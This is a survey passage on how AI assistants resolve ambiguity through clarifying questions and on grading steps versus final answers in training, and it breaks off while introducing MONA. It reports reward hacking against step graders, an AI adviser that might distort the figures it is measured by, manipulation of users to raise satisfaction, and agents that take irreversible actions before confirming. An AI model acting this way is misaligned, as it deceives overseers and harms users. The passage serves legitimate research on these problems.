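Once a user rejects an answer, the model has to work out which of its earlier interpretations was wrong. This is a credit assignment problem. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant records "before 6 p.m." and from then on considers only the wrong flights. The traveller rejects its suggestion, but the assistant can't tell from the rejection alone whether it misunderstood the time, the price or something else.

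Their method, Loci, goes through the possible intentions and asks which recorded interpretations would be wrong if each were the true one. The score of interpretation i is

c_i = total probability of the options that interpretation i rules out

Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "non-stop" and "under $300", and considers each 90% reliable. After the rejection, five flights remain possible. Three conflict only with the recorded time, so each has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081. A fourth conflicts only with the price and has the same weight. The fifth conflicts with both the price and the non-stop condition and has a weight of 0.009. Adding the weights of the flights that conflict with each condition, then dividing by the total weight of all five, gives scores of 0.73 for the time, 0.27 for the price and 0.03 for the non-stop condition, so the time is most likely to be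 wrong.

Loci then removes an interpretation with a high score, checks one with a middling score by asking the user, and keeps everything if all the scores are low. If it removes a correct interpretation, the assistant may have to ask for it again, while checking always requires a question.

Morosini and colleagues tested this in a version of Twenty Questions where they could insert errors and so knew where the errors were. When half of the interpretations were at risk of an inserted error, the interpretation Loci ranked as most likely to be wrong was a real error in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method. In freer conversations, where the model made its own mistakes, recovery with Loci took 46–79% fewer additional interactions than with the strongest alternative in each subject area. Loci took about 8 additional interactions on average, compared with about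 42 for starting over.

This is consistent with the advice to open a new conversation, because Laban and colleagues tell users to take their collected requirements with them, whereas the restart in this experiment kept only the rejected guess. In a test with hotel bookings and similar requests, where the assistant could quickly ask for lost details again, restarting took 3.17 interactions and Loci took 2.63.

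A model may also be bad at identifying its own errors. When Morosini and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, which of its interpretations were wrong, recovery took longer than with Loci, which cut the number of interactions by 41%. The misunderstanding that caused the error may also have led the model to misdiagnose it.

Like most goal-inference methods for robots, Loci needs a finite list of options that includes what the user wants. It also assumes that the user's wishes stay fixed. If the traveller decides halfway through that a morning flight would be better, Loci will search for an earlier misunderstanding even though there was none.

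## Deciding when to ask and when to commit

Loci looks for a misunderstanding after the user has rejected an answer. An assistant can also ask questions before it answers, but then it has to decide which to ask and when to stop. Database requests are convenient for studying this because a request in plain English often leaves several choices open, and researchers can check the result by running the query.

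In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026; not either of the Li teams in earlier sections) tested an agent that turns such requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, a museum worker asks for a ranking of the artifacts that need urgent care, but doesn't say how to measure urgency. The agent could inspect the database, question a simulated user, or end the task by submitting a query. Claude Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the user.

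The main test set had 171 requests with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each. The researchers kept only requests that the agent had solved when given every clarification in advance, so most failures came from something it could have asked about. Accuracy was 22.8% when the agent had to answer at once and 74.3% when it could ask as much as it liked. But it asked only 2.3 questions on average, and more than half of its correct answers relied on a correct guess about at least one unresolved ambiguity.

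Li and colleagues then told the agent to ask 2, 4, 6 or 10 questions before submitting. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, or about three points per extra question. Most questions addressed a real ambiguity when the agent asked only two. When it asked ten, an average of 4.8 did, while 2.9 were not critical and 1.8 were questions the user could not answer. Since the average request had only 3.6 ambiguities, some of the 4.8 must have addressed the same ambiguity as another question.

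### Questions the agent planned but never asked

Listing its questions first might help an agent, but it doesn't ensure that the agent asks them all. When Li and colleagues told an agent to do this, it planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident and wrote the query without deciding whether the remaining questions still mattered. Extra information about the database made this worse. An agent that received all of it at the start asked 2.0 questions and scored 69.6%.

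Their remedy, PlanPool, stores the list outside the conversation and blocks the final query until the agent has asked or deliberately dropped every question. In the museum example, the agent began with five questions. The user said to rank artifacts by a "conservation priority index", so the agent dropped a question about environmental risk. It then learned that no column in the database contained the index and added a question about its formula.

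Compared with an ordinary plan, PlanPool raised the share of ambiguities the agent asked about from 80.8% to 87.5%, its accuracy from 79.5% to 81.3%, and the average number of questions from 3.3 to 4.2. On another set of 225 requests, PlanPool again covered the most ambiguities, but its accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 70.7% for an agent that checked its own query for unsupported assumptions. Asking about more ambiguities makes an answer depend less on luck, but doesn't always make it more accurate.

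### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, choose questions with a rule from decision theory. Let b(θ) be the probability that θ is the right reading of the request, and U(θ, a) the value of action a under that reading. If the agent acts now, the most it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

For each question q, the agent considers every possible answer y and works out the revised probabilities b_y. The value of information is the expected improvement in its choice:

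VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the greatest value of information (VoI) if that value exceeds c, a measure of the time and effort the question takes from the user. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for a new laptop charger. The laptop came in two versions, one with a USB-C socket and one with a round socket, and the assistant thinks USB-C is 70% likely. The right charger is worth 10 and the wrong one −5, because the person has to return it. Ordering the USB-C charger now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5, on average. If the person can say which version they have, the assistant will order the right charger, which is worth 10, so the answer adds 4.5. If asking the question counts as −1, the assistant should ask.

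The last column of the table assumes that the shop accepts no returns, so the wrong charger is worth −20.

| Probability of USB-C | Value of the answer, returns accepted | Value of the answer, no returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

An assistant that is 95% confident it has chosen the right charger should order it if the shop accepts returns and ask if it doesn't. A fixed confidence threshold would treat both cases the same way. If a charger with both plugs costs the same, asking about the laptop has no value, because the answer wouldn't change the decision even though it would remove all doubt. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this principle to test agents on optimization problems, where a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

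Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities, and restrict it to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that it can consider every possible answer. In their tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the rule looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one. For example, learning that the museum's database had no column for the index was of little use until the agent asked for the formula.

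### Training a model to choose questions

A model can also learn from experience which questions pay off. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator. Each training example works as follows:

1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details.
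2. It hides between 1 and 15 of them and turns the rest into a short request.
3. The assistant questions a simulated user, who knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes its own description, and its reward is the share of hidden details that this description contains.

The assistant attempts each request 32 times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average. If the assistant can guess a detail correctly in every attempt, the average rises too, so guessing it gives no attempt an advantage.

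Training raised the share of hidden details that the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail. When it could ask none, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. When the trained models could choose when to stop asking, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. They had trained with a fixed number of questions, so they had never practised making that choice.

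In one study, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs by writing a request and answering as many of an assistant's questions as they wanted. They answered 2.8 questions per photograph with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and took 440 seconds instead of 534. The final descriptions also improved about twice as much with the trained assistant on a measure of similarity to the original. However, counting questions understates the effort of answering them, because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and conversations with it averaged 267 words instead of 195.

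### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that delays a question may do a lot of work on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. If C(t) is 60% and the agent can't undo those actions, the answer can have at most 40% of its original value.

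Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of delay by removing information from tasks and supplying it at different points in the run. On a set of short tasks with software tools, they counted how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. When the goal was unclear, the success rate was 78% if the agent received the answer a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, compared with 40% with no answer. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent. Supplying them halfway through still raised success slightly, from 33% to 36%. In code repair, learning about a missing rule even nine tenths of the way through raised success from 56% to 68%.

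The models tested, since replaced by newer ones, did not ask at the right time. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100. When those two did ask, their first question came about halfway through on average.

### An order locked too soon

Sometimes a single action removes every later chance to correct a mistake. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) analysed failed runs of AI agents, including some in which GPT-4o served customers in a simulated online shop. In one run, the agent modified a pending order before it had collected all the customer's changes. This locked the order, so the customer could no longer change a backpack. Unlike the Minecraft assistant, which could remove a wrong wall, the shop agent had no way to reopen the order.

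The value-of-information rule would have favoured asking whether the customer wanted any other changes. If there is a 20% chance of another change, and missing it would mean a loss of 15, the answer is worth 3. However, the annotators traced the failed run to the simulated customer's instructions, which mentioned a black lamp without specifying which of several. A question might not have settled that, but waiting would still have saved the backpack.

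Agents don't always know which action is final. In another run, a customer wanted to remove a garden hose from an order, and the agent cancelled the whole order because it wrongly thought it could cancel only part of it. *MobileGrail* (2026) gives an example from Dropbox, where tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation box, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. An agent that always expects a confirmation box will sometimes commit by accident.

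An agent may also mention an ambiguity only after it has acted. In one test condition of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B often went ahead with an irreversible cancellation even though another record also matched the request. In 63% of those runs, it told the user about the other match after the cancellation had gone through. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, suggests that people want a confirmation step when an action is irreversible or visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't make them want one.

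### Speaking before the sentence ends

Voice assistants have to make these decisions while the person is still talking. In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the commitment boundary as the point where a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or a request that software can execute. They distinguish it from the end of speech. A person may pause before saying enough to justify an action, or say enough for a useful first step long before finishing.

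*SayWhen* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for an assistant to announce and begin that first step before it has heard the full request. Suppose a customer has said only, "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether". The rest of the question might be about delivery, a return, an exchange or a cancellation. All four require the order's details, so the assistant can say "I'll pull up the order" and start retrieving them. Similarly, a robot can make a pie crust before it knows the filling.

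SayWhen has a language model write four likely completions of a customer's unfinished sentence, each with a plan for responding. It then looks for a step that all four plans share and drops any details that differ. The step may announce a task, look something up or report a known fact, but it can't change anything. The assistant waits at least 0.4 seconds before it speaks, and stays silent if the customer's next words contradict the step.

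Huang and colleagues measure regret by comparing what the assistant said early with what the completed request called for. A compatible statement scores 0, announcing the wrong task or lookup scores 2, and an unsupported fact, confirmation or change scores 3. Any other unsupported statement scores 1. They tested 72 unfinished requests, each with four possible endings. In the table, a success means the assistant said something useful before the customer finished and scored 0 for regret.

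| Source of the early statement | Successes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest completion only | 8.2% | 0.068 |
| Step shared by four generated plans | 6.0% | 0 |
| Fixed rules for shop requests | 31.7% | 0 |
| Fixed rules and generated plans | 32.0% | 0 |
| Step shared by the four correct plans | 64.5% | 0 |

Requiring all four plans to agree eliminated regret but lost a few successes. Mean regret was already low at 0.068, equivalent to announcing a wrong lookup in about one case in 30. Speed mattered more, because generating the plans took a median of 1.6 seconds, by which time many customers had finished speaking. Without that delay, the generated plans would have succeeded 22.2% of the time. Most of the combined system's successes came from simple rules that recognised requests to track, return, exchange, cancel or modify an order.

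Huang and colleagues also tested the rules in 30 simulated shop conversations. The assistant managed to speak early in 21 of them, starting about 1.5 seconds before the customer finished. It completed 16 tasks, the same number as an assistant that always waited. A version that spoke as soon as it could, without checking for later corrections, managed to speak early in 23 conversations and completed 18 tasks. Each task was run only once, so these differences may be due to chance, and the trial doesn't show that the check was worth the delay.

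### The case against asking more

Every question takes some of the user's attention. In the experiments, researchers represented this with a fixed penalty, but a real question disrupts someone little while they are still describing what they want, and more once they have turned to other work. If an agent asks too often, answering its questions may take more effort than delegating saves.

People can also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026) assigns questions a fixed cost and answers some chance of being wrong. Suppose a quarter of people misremember which version of the laptop they own. Following a person's answer then gives the right charger 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the assistant's own guess. With returns accepted, the improvement is worth 0.05 × 15, or 0.75, which is less than the question's cost of 1.

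The same people might recognise the right plug in a picture. If they choose wrongly only 5% of the time, their choice is worth 0.25 × 15, or 3.75, so showing the two chargers would be worthwhile even if it cost twice as much as the question. A draft can similarly help someone who can recognise what they want but can't describe it. The draft has to be easy to make and discard, though, and it can still do harm after being rejected, as the early answers that mislead chatbots show.

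The experiments on questioning don't establish when a draft would work better than a question. Participants in the study by M R and colleagues could look at the target photograph throughout, so they always had an answer available, and they saw no generated image until the end. Li and colleagues tested an agent that wrote a draft query before asking anything. Its questions covered 71.6% of the ambiguities, slightly fewer than the 73.9% covered by the agent without a draft. But the user never saw the draft, so they couldn't point out what was wrong with it.

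## Grading each step or only the final answer

An assistant can ask a question or show a draft to learn what a person wants from one task. Developers training a model also have to choose when to gather evidence. They can grade each step of its work (process supervision) or only the result (outcome supervision). Grading each step gives earlier feedback and shows where the work went wrong, but it requires a judge who can recognise a good step. Grading the result is easy when a program can check the answer, and it is closer to measuring what the developers want, but it gives little information about which step mattered.

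### A right answer with a wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model they trained at DeepMind. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model's solution had two steps:

1. Three outings with two changes each make 6 masks a day.
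2. Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", there are "2 days in a day", and 6 × 2 = 12.

The answer, 12, is right, so a program that checks only the answer gives the solution full marks. Training on that grade makes the model more likely to produce the whole solution, including the claim that there are two days in a day. A person who grades each step can reject that claim and still accept what is correct. But they have to read the solution closely and decide whether correct arithmetic with a nonsensical explanation counts as a mistake.

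### Two experiments with different results

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic problems. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those with the right answer, and repeated both steps. For process supervision, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which guided it on every step. Both models then answered each test problem 96 times, and the researchers chose one solution either by majority vote or with a grader, a second model trained to recognise good solutions.

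| Model trained on | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

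Outcome supervision produced almost as many right answers as grading each step and needed far less labelling, since a final answer is a few characters long and a written solution can run to several lines. But more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

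The grader trained on final answers also judged steps fairly well. Its verdicts partway through a solution matched human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the grader than working out the answer itself.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step feedback on harder competition problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. A grader trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. A single doubtful step could therefore give a solution a low score. For example, four steps at 0.99 and one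 at 0.2 give 0.19.

The researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem and used the grader to pick one. The step grader picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

These two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Their large step grader replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. Step labels gave better results with every amount of data. Labels based only on the final answer did worst, partly because they mark solutions like the one about face masks as correct.

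Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two studies mainly to the amount of step feedback. Uesato and colleagues trained their step grader on about 10,000 step labels, roughly an eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues used. In the controlled comparison, a little step feedback and a lot of outcome feedback also gave similar results. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. If 90% of a model's solutions to hard problems are wrong, marking another one wrong gives the grader very little information, and the first mistake in a ten-step solution could be in any of the ten steps.

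The studies also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues used their grader to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their result doesn't show that a model would learn to solve problems better if a step grader supplied its rewards.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Final grades may contain more information about individual steps than they seem to. Suppose a robot makes tea in a kettle or a pan, serves it in a cup or a glass, and receives only a total score:

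| | Cup | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2 | 1 |
| Pan | 1 | 0 |

Nobody graded the steps, but the totals show that the kettle is worth one point more than the pan and the cup one point more than the glass. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this works in general under certain conditions. Their method searches for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy π is then at most about

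H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of graded trajectories, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The bound grows less than exponentially with the length of the task. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many graded trajectories to keep the same bound.

The coverage assumption is that C is not too large. For each pair of situation and action, the researchers divide the probability that π reaches it by the probability that the policy that produced the data does. C is the largest of these ratios. If the robot never used the pan in the data, C is infinite for any policy that uses it, and the totals give no information about the pan.

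Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the data policy chooses at random, and π always takes the left option. If earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps, π takes each left option twice as often as the data policy, so C is 2. Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole trajectories, which gives a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million. Ratios this large made outcome supervision look far harder than process supervision.

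But for a language model, the situation normally includes everything written so far. Once two solutions differ, they never reach the same situation again, so the ratio at the last step is again 2²⁰. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss models that choose one piece of text at a time. The bound is then weak, although standard guarantees for step-level data depend on the same ratio. The theorem shows that final grades need not be much worse than step grades, but it doesn't explain why final grades work well for language models.

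### Why a step's promise can mislead

Trainers can also create step grades automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method in which a model finishes a partial solution many times, and the share of right answers becomes the grade for the latest step. This grade estimates Q, the expected result of taking an action and then continuing with some policy. Jia and colleagues prove that training on Q as the step reward can lead to the wrong behaviour, whereas training on the advantage, A = Q − V, preserves the best behaviour. COACH treats a trainer's ratings as a measure of this same advantage.

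Suppose a solver can choose a safe method that succeeds 80% of the time or a clever one that leads to a fork. One branch always succeeds and the other always fails. The model that finishes the partial solutions picks a branch at random, so the clever method has a Q of 0.5 at first. Taking the branch that succeeds then has a Q of 1.

| Path | Sum of Q | Sum of A | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
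| Safe method | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Clever method, right branch | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 1.0 |

V at the start is 0.65 if the model chooses each method half the time. Adding up Q favours the safe method because it counts the same expected success at both steps. The advantage counts only the change at each step, so the two methods' advantage sums differ by 0.2, which is the difference between their true success rates.

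### The turn to final answers in 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a model could get much better at competition mathematics without having its reasoning graded. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for a correct answer, checked by fixed rules, and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

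The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each answer an advantage based on how it compares with the model's other answers to the same question:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. If four are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so a nonsensical step in a right answer earns as much credit as the step that solved the problem. But useful steps should appear more often in right answers, and the method can grade many answers. The training run used more than five million (10,400 updates with 512 answers each), compared with the 75,000 solutions that people labelled for Lightman and colleagues.

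DeepSeek had also tried step grading. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons for dropping it: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a model trained with a learned grader finds ways to exploit it. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also reports no benefit from any of the many kinds of step reward tested, across three model sizes and two datasets.

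Exploiting a grader in this way is called reward hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one model learned to give empty or meaningless answers that its step grader rated highly. Another put its entire solution into a single long step. In an agent task in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step reward kept rising while the real success rate peaked and then fell.

However, DeepSeek avoided learned graders of final answers for the same reason. R1-Zero's success is therefore stronger evidence that rewards should be hard to exploit than that step feedback adds nothing. In mathematics, a fixed rule is much easier to write for the answer than for each step. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which a check of the final answer can't detect. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

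### Long tasks with few successes

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a single final signal becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers construct signals for individual steps in both training and evaluation.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one wrong step ruins the task.

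| Steps in the task | Chance of success | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | almost 0% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 91% |

When all 16 attempts fail, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An attempt that went wrong at step 99 gets the same reward as one that went wrong at step 1. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which makes the problem less severe.

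One remedy is to add rewards for steps that a program can check. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, a different team from the one that studied voice assistants, used fixed rules to check things like whether an equation holds or whether quoted evidence appears in its source. The total reward is

w × (final grade) + (1 − w) × (step checks)

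Both grades lie between 0 and 1. After first training on final grades alone, the researchers drew a new random w for each group of attempts. On questions that require facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 57.73% with final grades alone to 60.18%. Step checks can distinguish between attempts even when all of them fail or all of them succeed.

But this reward can rank a wrong answer above a right one. If w is 0.3, a wrong answer that passes every check earns 0.7, while a right answer that passes half of them earns only 0.65. The researchers still measured a small improvement, so such cases evidently didn't dominate training.

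### Redistributing the final grade

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, use step signals to divide up the credit from the final grade instead of adding to it. Their method, TASPO, gives action t the credit

A × w_t

where A is the advantage of the whole attempt. The weights w_t are all positive and average one. After a success with an advantage of 1, four actions might get weights of 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. Every action still gets positive credit, and the average is still 1, but some actions get more than others. After a failure, the actions that seem better get smaller weights, and so less of the blame.

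TASPO sets the weights with the help of a separate language model, which reads the successful attempts at the same task and extracts advice, such as a condition that must hold before an action will work. The model then checks which advice applies to the attempt in question. TASPO compares how likely the agent was to choose each action with and without this advice, and treats an action that the advice makes more likely as better supported.

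On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, TASPO raised a small model's success rate from 74.2% to 86.3%. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 75.0% with ordinary GRPO training, 81.7% with a step signal added as a second training objective, 87.9% with TASPO, and only 28.1% with the step signal alone. These results support keeping the final grade as the main training signal and using step signals only to refine it.

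Part of the gain over ordinary training may come from the model that extracted the advice, which was much larger than the agent. When Yang and colleagues instead used a randomly chosen successful attempt as the advice, the success rate was 79.2%. TASPO also has no advice to learn from if every attempt fails, and the advantage is then zero, so the method can't help with the longest tasks until the agent begins to succeed at them.

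Chen and colleagues warn of another risk with step signals. Researchers may train and evaluate an agent using the same assumptions about progress. For example, if both the reward and the test count every relevant document the agent opens, the agent's score could improve without it finishing more tasks.

### When step rewards preserve the best behaviour

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when training on step rewards is safe in principle. For every history h of the task so far, they require that

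best actions under the step rewards ⊆ best actions for the final result

The symbol ⊆ means that every action in the first set is also in the second. "Best" counts all the rewards still to come, not just the next one. If the condition holds at every history, a policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the final result. If it fails at some history, an optimal policy for the step rewards may choose an action there that is worse for the final result. A tie for best under the step rewards breaks the condition if one of the tied actions is worse for the final result.

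Suppose an agent can look up two pages before it answers a question, and has a 50% chance of being right if it answers now. Reading a summary page would raise this chance to 70%, and no second page would raise it further. An index page wouldn't help by itself, but it would lead to a page that raises the chance to 90%. If the reward for each step is the immediate increase in this chance, the summary gets 0.2 and the index gets 0. An agent that considers only the next reward will choose the summary, although the index leads to a better final result. The value-of-information rule for asking questions had the same weakness because it accounted only for the next question.

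If later improvements also count toward the current choice, multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the index is worth 0.4γ, which is more than 0.2 when γ is above 0.5. Wu and colleagues varied this factor when they trained small models to choose tools and then answer. As γ rose from 0.50 to 0.70, the models' choices shifted from short-sighted behaviour toward the optimal plan. The condition held throughout their test set once γ reached somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, and the results hardly changed above that.

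At γ = 1, the rewards in the example are a case of potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The trainer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to each step's reward:

new reward = old reward + Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The potential is zero once the task has ended. Over a whole episode, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the new total is

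old total − Φ(start)

Every attempt starts from the same situation and loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If future rewards are discounted, the term for the next situation has to be multiplied by the discount factor.

The example uses the chance of a right answer as the potential:

| Choice | First page | Second page | Answering, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
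| Summary | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.2 |
| Index | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.4 |

Both totals equal the final chance of being right minus the 0.5 at the start. The potential doesn't have to be accurate. If the trainer wrongly gives the index page a potential of 0.1, the steps into and out of that page earn −0.4 and 0.8, which still add up to 0.4. A poor choice of potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best.

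In experiments by Wu and colleagues, models trained with a shaped reward behaved much like models trained on final results, while those trained on immediate progress were short-sighted. A small pretrained language model trained on immediate progress, with tools described in words, also became short-sighted. But the tasks were small enough for the researchers to compute the optimal plan. The condition also concerns only the best possible policy, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

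### Learning to find the mistake from final verdicts

Uesato and colleagues observed that a grader of final answers can learn to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a training method called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. Only the verdict affects its reward. The method works because a model that checks the steps carefully is more likely to reach the right verdict.

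One problem is to find the value of 0 raised to a huge power. A solution applies the rule that a positive number raised to the power 0 equals 1, and concludes that the answer is 1. A grader that notices the rule is for an exponent of 0, not a base of 0, will find the faulty step and reject the answer. If the verdict is right, training reinforces everything the grader wrote, including the step labels.

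Fan and colleagues trained a small model on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. Its score for finding the first mistake in mathematical solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, higher than the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training. A similar model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts before giving its labels, but only 0.7 when it had to give them immediately.

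The method worked less well on records of agents using search engines and other tools, where accuracy at finding the first mistake rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across three models. In mathematics, a wrong answer usually follows from an invalid step, but an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored something useless, even though no single step was clearly wrong.

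Fan and colleagues express this as a lower bound on how much the thoughts reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

U is the uncertainty about the final verdict before the grader thinks, E is the uncertainty due to the grader's errors, and L is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once every step label is known. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely, so U is 1 bit, and the grader's verdict is wrong 5% of the time, so E is 0.29 bits. If the step labels determine the verdict, L is 0 and the thoughts must contain at least 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits about the steps. If L is 0.6 bits, as it might be in an agent task, that minimum falls to 0.11 bits.

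Even in mathematics, a grader can learn a shortcut. One older model kept getting better at judging final answers while its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined, which a trainer who checked only its judgments of final answers would have missed.

### When the goal is also in doubt

In all the mathematics experiments, the goal was known, so step grades judged only how well the model pursued it. The robots and chatbots in earlier sections had to work out what the goal was.

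Checking each step carefully doesn't solve that problem. The assistant that misheard a request for a flight after 6 p.m. could have searched, compared prices and booked without another mistake. A grader with the same misunderstanding would approve every step and the result. The Minecraft assistant's trainers could reward each correct block because their simulator contained the plan for the house, but no such record exists of what a new user wants.

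Final grades also become less reliable when they depend on a person's judgement. Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on steps and feedback on final answers to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a bad step in mathematics usually makes the right answer harder to reach. If the final grade is a user's reported satisfaction, a bad step such as manipulating the user could raise the grade.

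## Approving steps without rewarding their results

Grading steps can make a model more accurate, but some researchers favour it mainly for safety. If training rewards only results, a model learns whatever raises the measured result, including methods its overseers don't understand and wouldn't want. An AI adviser trained on business returns, for example, might learn to distort the figures that measure those returns. Process supervision would instead reward the adviser for decisions that make sense to an informed person before the results are known. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, though they had never seen it work in space. Overseers can also judge the process when results take decades to arrive, as with long-range forecasts.

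One objection to this approach is that training on results usually produces better results, at least by the developers' own measure, so developers will always be tempted to do it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding step grades to ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't stop the agent from learning to cheat. The agent still earns credit at each step for the rewards that come later, so if cheating leads to the highest final reward, it learns to cheat in a way that passes the step checks. Potential-based shaping has the same weakness, because the behaviour it preserves may be a hack.

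### Two training objectives

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation s_i learns to choose the action a that maximizes
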